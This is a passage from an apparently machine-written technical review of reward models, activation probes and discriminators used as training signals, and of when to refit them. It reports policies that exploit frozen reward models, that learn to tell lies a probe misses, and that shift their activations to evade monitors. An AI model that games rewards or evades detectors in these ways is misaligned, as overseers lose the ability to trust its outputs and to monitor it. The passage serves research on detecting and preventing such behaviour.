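| Counselling, frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, frozen reward model | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties reduced the decline but didn't remove it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model once on the habits they had found and used it for a new run. The policy still exploited the retrained model, presumably through other faults, and adding penalties again gave better results.

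### A frozen critic that lasted

A reward model can sometimes work without being updated. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with no KL penalty. The only reward came from a frozen critic, a network that predicts from the answer so far whether the final result will be correct. Three runs of 310 to 378 steps matched ordinary training in which a program checked every answer.

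The critic was unusually well prepared. Li and colleagues first trained it alongside the policy for 800 steps, during which a program labelled about 560,000 answers. They then froze it and restarted the policy from step 700, so the critic had already learned from answers by a slightly later version of the policy it was about to score. The policy had also finished most of its learning, so it would probably change less than a new one.

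The critic still gave longer answers lower scores even when they were just as correct, which the policy could exploit. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning and answered straight away. They fixed this in two stages, using 512 labeled answers. They first subtracted the average effect of length, then replaced the score with 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 if it didn't, which removed the incentive to push a passing score any higher. With only the first correction, the policy did better for a while than one trained the ordinary way, then lost the gain.

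Adjusting the threshold can't fix every frozen detector. In Cooper's run with a frozen reward model, the average reward was close to 1.0 while accuracy collapsed, so many wrong answers must have scored almost as high as correct ones could. Any threshold low enough to accept the correct answers would also have accepted those wrong ones.

Other developers keep the run short. In one experiment, *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a policy for 40 steps with a frozen critic as its only reward. The critic judges each proposed idea several times, and the majority verdict becomes the reward. Voting reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistake the critic makes every time.

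### Steps until a frozen detector failed

| Study | Frozen detector | Policy size (parameters) | Policy learning rate | KL penalty weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Reward model that checks answers | 1.5 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | Accuracy collapsed from about step 120 |
| Baldo and colleagues | Preference reward model | 35 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Penalty included | Benchmark scores below their peak by steps 150–200 |
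| Chi and colleagues | Discriminator | 3–14 billion across the study | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | Very long answers after about 300 steps |
| Cui and colleagues | Process reward model, alongside a program's verdict | 7 billion | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | Critic with a threshold | 4 billion | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | No failure in 310–378 steps |

These numbers aren't general limits, because the amount of training in a step varies widely. Baldo and colleagues score 512 answers per step, so their benchmark results had declined by the time the reward model had scored about 100,000 answers. Chi and colleagues score 2,048 per step, so their discriminator had scored about 600,000 answers when it failed.

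The penalty weights aren't comparable either. Cooper's published algorithm, for example, resets the reference to the current policy at every iteration, so its penalty does little to keep the policy near where it started. The studies also define failure differently, and a benchmark score can fall well before anyone would notice a change in the answers.

*SimHack* (2026) measures time to failure as the first step at which at least half of a policy's answers exploit a flaw in the reward. Even with the same starting policy, changing the order of the training problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate could move that step considerably. Some policies that exploited the flaw more often before training took longer to reach that step than policies that had seldom done so.

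How a developer trains the detector also affects when and how the policy exploits it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two reward models built from the same network and the same data, one trained with step labels and one without. The policy began to exploit the one trained without labels much later, by writing a single reasoning step and stopping. With the other, it gave empty or meaningless answers.

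### Intervals between never and every step

Hong et al., Chi et al. and Cui et al. each compare a frozen detector with one that they update at every step. Their results show that updates help, but not how often a developer needs them. Cooper's frozen reward model lasted about 120 steps, so an update every 20 or 50 steps might have worked just as well with much less computation.

A developer also cannot assume it is safe to keep refitting at an interval just shorter than the time to the first failure. By step 100 the policy has already moved towards answers that its first reward model overrated, and it may exploit a flaw in the next one sooner. It could also take longer if the refit reward model has learned from more varied answers.

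A useful experiment would run the same training with updates every 1, 5, 25 and 100 steps and give each reward model the same number of labelled answers. Otherwise, the most frequently updated model would usually have the most data. The existing evidence covers only parts of this range. PRIME worked about as well with scores one update old as with current ones. In Baldo and colleagues' runs, adding new penalties every five steps was often enough to slow the decline. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, which reused old labels, refitting too often made the policy worse.

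### Avoiding learned rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules instead of a learned reward for reasoning tasks. The rules checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company avoided neural reward models because policies tend to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes substantial computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with these rules for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers at 512 per step.

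Cooper's results support this choice where a good rule exists, since the rule alone came within about half a point of the updated reward model on MATH500. But a rule can't score helpfulness or harmlessness, and DeepSeek used reward models for those when it trained R1. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model. DeepSeek matched the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers across the dataset to keep the reward model from learning to prefer longer ones.

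This reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added layer to output a score. Updating it at every step would have meant training a second network of about 660 billion parameters alongside the first. DeepSeek instead limited its use, adding preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek explains that more steps with these rewards may lead the policy to exploit them, and shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

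## Activation probes used as training signals

A probe on one layer of a language model may have only a few thousand weights, so fitting it takes far less computation than training a second network the size of DeepSeek's. But a probe that reads the policy's own activations can become inaccurate if the policy starts writing new kinds of answers or encoding the same answers differently.

### New answers and new encodings

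Researchers use the term representation drift for a change in how a model encodes the same text. To separate its effect on a probe's average score from the effect of new answers, let s₀(x) be the probe's score for an answer x when the original model reads it, and s(x) its score when the current policy reads it. Then

rise in average score = (average s₀ on new answers − average s₀ on old answers) + average of (s − s₀) on new answers.

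Suppose the company's helpfulness probe averages 0.50 at the start of training and 0.80 at the end. The developer runs the new answers through a saved copy of the original model, where the same probe averages 0.60. The new answers account for 0.10 of the rise, and drift for the other 0.20.

Refitting the probe on the old labelled answers can correct the drift, but only new labels can show whether the remaining 0.10 comes from better answers or a new kind of padding.

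The way a developer trains on the score affects how much drift to expect. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

gradient = average of s(x) × ∇log p(x) + average of ∇s(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the policy writes x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The s(x) × ∇log p(x) term makes high-scoring answers more probable. The ∇s(x) term raises the scores of answers the policy has already written, by changing their activations.

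Reinforcement learning normally uses only the ∇log p(x) part of the gradient and treats the score as a plain number, so any drift is a side effect. A developer who sends gradients back through the probe uses ∇s(x), which rewards drift directly. The policy's answers may also change, because the same activations determine its next words, but the score can improve without them changing.

### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

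Drift occurs even when nobody trains against the probe. Duan fitted linear probes for four properties, including harmfulness and the presence of personal information, on chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. He then froze the probes and updated the models in routine ways. He scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

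Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, did so in about 2%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports similar losses after fine-tuning, roughly 8–10 points of AUC on a 3-billion-parameter model. It also covers probes that use each activation's distance from a set of reference activations. The better version of these probes lost about 1 point or less on average on a 7-billion-parameter model.

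The information usually survived. In 42 cases that Duan checked, new probes fitted to the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. He also repaired the original probes without labels. He ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but his criterion was lenient, since the map only had to recover at least half the loss or bring the AUC above 0.70.

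Drift can also be fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes on small language models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A map like Duan's restored them in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the drift involved more than a change of direction.

These repairs suggest that a developer could realign the probe and collect new labels on separate schedules. Realigning needs only computation, so it could happen often, while people could add labels whenever they have time to judge new answers.

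### Gradients through a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* sends gradients through the probe, so it directly tests refitting under pressure to drift. Its harmfulness experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with no safety training. The probe gave harmful text positive scores, and training penalised every token that scored above −1. A KL penalty limited changes to ordinary answers.

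Training lasted 50 steps, with 16 new answers per step. When the probe was frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the policy still complied with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how much an answer helps with a harmful request, stayed above 0.40. Refitting the probe after every step substantially reduced harmful compliance.

When the probe was frozen, the activations of harmful and harmless text both moved in the same direction, until even the harmful ones fell on the harmless side of the boundary. The two groups were still separate, so a developer could have restored much of the probe's accuracy by moving its threshold. That would not have fixed the training signal, because the gradient of a linear probe points in the same direction wherever the threshold is, and the policy could have shifted its activations again. The directions of the refit probes rotated by up to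 about 90 degrees from the original over the run.

Refitting the probe from its old weights or from scratch gave similar results, and both kinds of refit were thorough. When a single linear probe continued from its old weights, it took 2,000 gradient steps after each policy update, compared with the one to five discriminator updates typical of GANs. Each refit needed current activations for 1,500 labelled answers, many more than the 16 answers in a policy step. Like the Cooper and PRIME experiments, this one did not test any refitting interval between every step and never.

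The same method made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more honest. On a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of probes that it had to satisfy all at once. Its answers stayed coherent, and the improvement came mostly from the model challenging false premises or admitting things the original model had concealed.

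In the harmfulness results, the selected policies explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, but some answers reinterpreted the request, as when a request for bomb-making instructions produced a recipe for a "bomb" dish. Many others were broken text, especially from Mistral. More refitting would not have fixed the broken text, because the probe measures harm and broken text is harmless.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried a milder version, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on toxic comments with a frozen probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss. On 100 test prompts, the model gave 35 toxic responses, compared with 38 without the probe. The training probe's AUC was 0.942, while new probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the scores of both toxic and non-toxic text but left their order mostly intact,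 much as in the Llama and Mistral experiments.

### Goodfire's feature rewards

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes as rewards without applying them to the policy's activations during training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to target hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The policy was Gemma 3, Google's 12-billion-parameter chat model.

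A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checked claims in Gemma's answers using web search and graded Gemma's attempts to fix its mistakes. Four probes were then fitted to imitate these judgements. One finds factual claims, another estimates the probability that each is unsupported, and the other two score Gemma's attempts to retract or correct a claim.

During training, the policy kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed the result, and the relevant probe scored the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues multiplied this score by the original Gemma's ratings for legibility and staying on topic. They also steered the policy towards a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. The run lasted 360 optimiser steps, and the probes stayed frozen throughout.

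The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It also used the probes at test time to flag claims and choose among 32 attempted fixes for each.

| Source of the reduction | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The policy made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Fixes inserted into an answer led to fewer false claims later in it | 35 |
| The fixes resolved existing false claims | 13 |

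Only the first 10 points measure how much training improved the policy's unaided answers. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% without reinforcement learning when it had the same monitoring and its own fixes were inserted. Training improved on that, but much of the benefit came from using the probes while the model wrote.

Using the probes as the reward was also much cheaper than using Gemini. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. A shorter account, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, puts the cost of all 360 steps at roughly $2,500 and doesn't explain the difference. The comparison covers only the rewards, not the data labeling that Gemini still had to do for the probes. Refitting the probes on new answers would have required more of those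 labels.

### What a frozen copy prevents

Because the copy's weights never change, s equals s₀ in the decomposition above and the drift term is zero. The gradient also can't pass through the copy into the policy, and the policy can raise its score only by writing different text.

That difference may still reflect wording rather than accuracy. The copy and the probe together form a fixed function from text to score, so they are a frozen reward model, and policies have exploited several such models. Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple probe on existing features has less room to learn misleading patterns than a large reward model. Their ratings for legibility and relevance also rule out some easy ways to raise the score.

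Prasad and colleagues looked for several kinds of exploitation and found little. The trained policy averaged 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it was not avoiding false claims by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so the answers had not become noticeably better or worse overall. But Gemini supplied both the labels and the final measurements, so the probes and the gold score may share its mistakes. They audited Gemini's judgements by hand, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

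The probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 fixes, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained policy. The team could therefore discard the copy after training instead of running two 12-billion-parameter models. The test used one training run, which never rewarded the policy for changing its activations, so it shows only that this run caused little harmful drift. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues say longer optimisation might change it.

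### Lie detectors in preference learning

A policy can learn to evade a detector even when the detector always reads the original model's activations. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They fitted a probe to 5% of the dataset and used it to help label the rest.

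The simulated labellers preferred lies unless the probe detected them. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the resulting choices and then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against it. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several of the Llama model's answers to each question. They refit neither the probe nor the reward model.

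The result depended heavily on the probe's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. Under these values, a lie is worth 2 − 3 × (true positive rate) on average, so a policy that can't predict which lies the probe will catch does better by telling the truth whenever the rate is above one third. At a rate of 57%, the average lie is worth 0.29, against 1 for the truth. Yet a policy trained with that probe lied in 93% of its answers, because it had learned to write the kinds of lies the probe missed. At a rate of 95%, the policy lied in 8% of its answers.

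Deception rose abruptly to above 85% once the probe's true positive rate fell below about 70%. A reward model that could learn the probe's mistakes more accurately raised the true positive rate needed for an honest policy by about 15 percentage points. This suggests that a probe accurate enough for today's reward models may not be accurate enough for better ones.

The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was mediocre. When the probe's true positive rate was about 70%, a strong penalty pushed deception towards zero, while a weight below 0.05 produced policies that told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. When the true positive rate was about 90%, the weight made much less difference. The penalty kept the policy close to a reference model that seldom lied, so it would probably not encourage honesty if the reference model were deceptive.

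Cundy and Gleave also trained policies with direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the policy's own. Those policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic true positive rates, and changing the KL weight had no significant effect. Training on fixed answers gave the policies less opportunity to find lies that the detector missed.

The probe still scored many lies from the policy that lied 93% of the time well above truthful answers, though below its threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but raised more false alarms. Refitting the probe with new labels on those lies might have helped further, but Cundy and Gleave did not do this. They recommend a true positive rate above 90%, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest model, little exploration, and an additional monitor that is not used in training.

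### New classifiers after attribute removal

Earlier research on fairness used the same kind of training for the opposite purpose: it tried to remove information about a property from a model's activations, rather than teach the model to have the property. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) trained small networks to classify tweets without encoding the author's race, gender or age.

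An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used the list for the main task, such as predicting sentiment. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict an attribute of the tweet's author from the same list, and the encoder was trained to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance, so the method appeared to work.

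Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same design and data as the adversary.

| Main task | Attribute | Recovered without an adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
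| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Training had removed some of the information, but less than the adversary's score suggested. On tweets that neither network had seen, the new classifier for race in the sentiment task scored even higher, at 59.7%. The adversary had been updated frequently throughout training, but its score was still not a reliable measure of the information left in the encoding. The encoder was trained only against the adversary's current weights, so information could remain that a new classifier could learn to detect once the encoding was fixed.

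Periodically restarting the adversary from random weights worked no better than the other methods tested. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn its main task at all.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes information from a fixed set of representations. It trains a linear classifier with weights w, then replaces each representation x with

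x − (w·x / w·w) w,

which leaves that classifier nothing to read. A new classifier can often still find the attribute in another direction, so the method trains another one, removes its direction as well, and repeats. The gender experiments used 35 rounds.

A later paper, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), achieved comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection, using the difference between the two groups' average representations. It also disturbed the remaining information less. The number of refits needed therefore depends partly on how well each direction is chosen. Neither method involves a policy that adapts between rounds, and such adaptation could make one well-chosen direction insufficient.

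Unlike these researchers, a developer who uses a probe to train for honesty wants dishonesty to remain readable. The attribute experiments are mildly reassuring, because the information was hard to erase even with training designed to erase it. But a probe's success during training can also be misleading when the goal is to keep information readable. Dingeto added small linear predictors to a model and trained them together with it to keep chosen words readable in its activations. With 512 words, the predictors' loss fell, but a new probe could read none of the added information. Because each word was rare, the predictors had learned to predict "absent" nearly every time. After Dingeto corrected for this rarity, new probes reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99.

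### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers think developers should not train on a model's internals at all, and should keep internal detectors for auditing instead. Wehner and Fritz credit the writer Zvi Mowshowitz with naming such training "the most forbidden technique". When a model behaves well, developers need a way to tell whether it is honest or has only learned to look honest, and the model's activations may be the last source of evidence that training has not shaped. If a probe finds no dishonesty after developers have trained on those activations, the dishonesty may be gone or the probe may no longer be able to detect it.

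Opponents also worry that a developer under commercial pressure may adopt a technique that improves the product and assume that monitoring still works until someone proves otherwise. By then, the detector needed to show the damage may have stopped working.

The most important objection to refitting is that the schedule that works best during training could do the most damage to monitoring afterwards. If a policy evades a frozen probe by shifting its activations, the developer can fit another probe after training. But when the developer refits throughout training, each shift soon stops working, and training most rewards the policy for becoming hard for any probe of that kind to read.

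Supporters of training on probes reply that all training optimises some imperfect measure, including training on outputs, which rewards answers that look good to a judge. They argue that an internal signal might distinguish a model that tells the truth for the right reasons from one that behaves well only when it detects a test. They see no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. A reward model built by adding one output to a language model is already much like a probe on that model's last layer.

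Supporters also argue that training tends to find the easiest way to raise a score, so the probe only needs to be robust enough that becoming honest is easier than hiding dishonesty. Even if one kind of probe fails, other tools and probes for other properties may still work. They add that internal detectors are not yet reliable enough for audits to depend on, so a ban would protect a benefit that developers don't yet have and prevent the experiments that could settle the question.

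Experiments so far partly support both arguments. Research on evading monitors has shown that models can learn to escape detection by some probes. But Wehner and Fritz found that keeping probes out of training doesn't necessarily preserve what they can detect. After they trained a model on preferences chosen by a text classifier, new toxicity probes fitted afterwards reached an AUC of only 0.770, compared with 0.926 when a probe chose the preferences. They ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

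*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests the objection to refitting more directly. It trains models against a single linear probe, then fits new probes to the finished models and measures how well the new probes detect harmful text.

| Schedule for the training probe | AUC of a new probe, Mistral | AUC of a new probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.88 | 0.89 |
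| Frozen | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Refit after every step, from its previous weights | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Refit after every step, from scratch | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Refitting did almost no measurable damage here. But these figures come from each model's most readable layer and from existing labelled texts, so they don't measure how well a probe would detect harm in text the trained policies write. The runs also lasted only 50 steps, and some later layers did become harder to read when the probe was refit from scratch each time.

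## Refitting when a measurement calls for it

A developer can keep a detector frozen until a measurement suggests that it is stale, instead of refitting it after a set number of steps. This is attractive because the time to failure varies so much. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against a language-model judge with a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. In six of the eight settings, the policy began to exploit the bias between step 68 and step 478, and in the other two it never did. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature.

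### Why benchmark accuracy can stay high

A frozen detector's accuracy on a fixed, labelled test set can't be used to decide when to refit it, because that accuracy doesn't change as the model trains. Hong and colleagues' frozen reward model would have had the same benchmark accuracy at step 1 as at step 120, when the policy trained against it began to collapse.

Refitting a detector can change its measured accuracy, but the figure still describes answers other than the ones the policy now gives. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other outputs may be misleading. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible answers. Two each make up 49% of the starting policy's outputs, and the detector ranks them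 correctly against each other. The third makes up 2%, and the detector scores it highest although it is the worst. The detector is right on about 92% of random pairs of different answers from the starting policy. If training raises the worst answer's share to 90% and leaves the others with 5% each, the detector is right on only about 3% of such pairs.

Errors among high-scoring answers do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate the result of training when true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the detector's scores have the same distribution but may be in the wrong order. The policy's average true quality is then

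∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The factor e^(u/β) makes high-scoring answers count far more than low-scoring ones. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these results for a policy that starts at an average quality of 0.5:

| Detector | Random pairs ranked correctly | KL divergence after training (nats) | True quality after training |
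|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 75% | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 75% | 1.30 | 0.60 |

Neither benchmark accuracy nor KL divergence distinguishes the harmless 75% detector from the harmful one. KL divergence is still useful as a warning that the policy has moved, since measuring it takes little compute and no labels. But the distance at which the gold score peaks depends on the detector, so a developer needs some other measurement to decide what distance is too far.

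Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well a policy trained against it will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by corrupting different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold score for the others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's success was 0.61 under PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Tests that compared high-ranked answers with middling ones predicted the results of PPO better. Testing on only the starting policy's answers, instead of a mixture from several models, made no consistent difference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that reward models that reason before they score do better on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses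 once a policy trains against them.

### Auditing fresh outputs

A more direct check is to label some of the policy's current outputs and see how often the detector is right. Suppose its true accuracy is 90% and the developer labels 200 fresh outputs. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or about 2.1 points.

A fall to 85% is therefore barely detectable. If the developer refits whenever the detector gets 172 or fewer of the 200 right, a healthy detector will give a false alarm in about 4% of audits, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 audits is more than half. Audits will also miss a fall to 85% about a third of the time. Detecting the fall nine times out of ten, with false alarms in about 5% of audits, would take about 360 labels per audit.

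Rare failures are much harder to find. If 1% of outputs exploit the detector, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 82%, and the developer would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Such failures barely change the detector's accuracy. The audit would need about 8,000 labels to tell 90% accuracy from 89% as reliably as 90% from 85%.

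Sampling mostly from high-scoring outputs means far fewer labels are needed to find exploits. Suppose the exploiting outputs are 1% of the total but all score in the top 5%. They then make up a fifth of that group, and a random sample of 20 outputs from it has a 99% chance of including at least one. In support of this approach, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploitation was more common among outputs whose reward had risen during training than among outputs in general.

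The developer should report accuracy on the high-scoring group separately. If the detector is right on 50% of the top-scoring 5% of outputs and 92% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 89.9%. *CriticHack* (2026) found that the overall evaluation of a visual reward model for robots hid errors on the outputs that training made more common. Oversampling high-scoring outputs won't reveal whether the detector wrongly gives excellent answers low scores.

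### Comparing the score with a stronger judge

If human labels are too slow, a stronger model can check the detector at intervals. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training answer.

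The stronger judge's score and GPT-4o-mini's score both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues treat the divergence between the two curves as the warning, not the size of the gap. A judge that always scores ten points too high creates a constant gap, but that bias can't make the other judge's score fall. The delay before refitting depends on how much evidence the developer wants. A developer who waited for three lower scores in a row would have acted at step 300 at the earliest, 60 steps after the peak. The method also assumes that the stronger judge's errors stay roughly constant as the policy changes, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge the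 two curves alone can't confirm.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked the training judge every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria it had begun to mark as satisfied since the previous check, because an average score mixes old successes with new mistakes. They then measured the share of these criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%, although GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel's majority on about 83% of criteria for the starting policy's answers. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend.

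They also tested a measurement that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use this measurement to decide when to stop or refit, but it provides no labels for the refit.

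### Disagreement among detectors

A developer can also train several detectors and watch for outputs where their scores differ. This needs no new labels and can find answers unlike anything in the training data, for which each detector has to extrapolate. It cannot find mistakes that all the detectors make.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why with a simple model. Each of J detectors has an error made of a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance I. Then

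error variance of the average score = S + I/J,

expected disagreement = I × (J − 1)/J.

Suppose four detectors share an error with variance S, and each also has an independent error with variance I. If S is 0 and I is 1, their disagreement is 0.75 and the error variance of their average is 0.25. If S is 1 and I is 0.2, the disagreement falls to 0.15, but the error variance rises to 1.05. A developer who refit only when disagreement was high would refit the first group, whose average is more accurate, and leave the second alone.

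No analysis of the detectors' scores alone can reveal a bias they all share. If every detector gives padded answers two extra points, the scores are the same as they would be if padded answers really were two points better. Only evidence from outside the group of detectors can distinguish the two cases.

Detectors are likely to share errors because developers often build them from the same base model, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models with separate pretraining runs generalised better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, but policies still exploited errors that all the members of a group shared.

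### Watching for a known bias

When developers already know a detector's weakness, they can measure it directly. The company MiniMax did this for length bias when it trained its reasoning model M1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the reward model preferred longer answers regardless of how good the reasoning was. MiniMax tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the reward model's architecture, but these often failed to prevent the bias from affecting reinforcement learning.

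MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training. If the policy's answers grew longer and earned more reward without solving more tasks or reasoning in greater depth, the company immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also reshaped, clipped and normalised the rewards so that extreme scores had less influence. The account shows that a major developer relied on a trigger, but it includes no threshold and no comparison with a fixed schedule, so we can't judge from it how well the trigger worked.

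Harder problems can need longer answers, so an alarm based on length alone would sometimes flag real progress as a problem. Checking task success as well helps avoid these false alarms.

Correcting for length does not always require a full refit. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of a feature such as length and subtracts it from the score, much as Li and colleagues did with their critic. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, keeps its reward model fixed and lowers the positive scores of answers that are too long. These corrections take little compute, but they do not fix the reward model's other faults.

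*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a discriminator simple enough for a developer to see its bias toward long answers before the policy exploits it. The discriminator adds up eight weighted features of an answer. In one version, length contributes 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ² to the score, where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. An answer of 1,024 tokens gains about 2.0 points from its length, and one of 2,048 tokens gains about 5.3. When the discriminator was frozen, the policy wrote longer answers to raise its score. Refitting the discriminator as the policy changed suppressed this behavior, even though length remained one of the features.

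Monitoring one bias does not detect others. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, and a policy that apologised until training collapsed. Monitoring answer length might never have detected this problem. The policy's hidden states differed between exploiting and normal answers, which suggests that a probe could help find exploits nobody has thought to measure.

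### Generative adversarial post-training for music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a measurement to decide when to refit a discriminator. Its policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Frozen reward models score how well the chords fit the melody, and fixed rules penalise faults such as long silences. Trained on these rewards alone, the policy tended to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything.

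Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that estimates the probability D that a chord sequence came from the dataset of human music. The policy receives an extra reward of −ln(1 − D). For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the extra reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeded 1.0.

The run lasted 1,000 policy updates. The discriminator received 40 updates during the first 200 policy updates and 27 during the other 800, or about one for every 30 policy updates in that later stretch. Each discriminator update consisted of eight gradient steps.

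| Training | Harmony, test melodies | Diversity, test melodies | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
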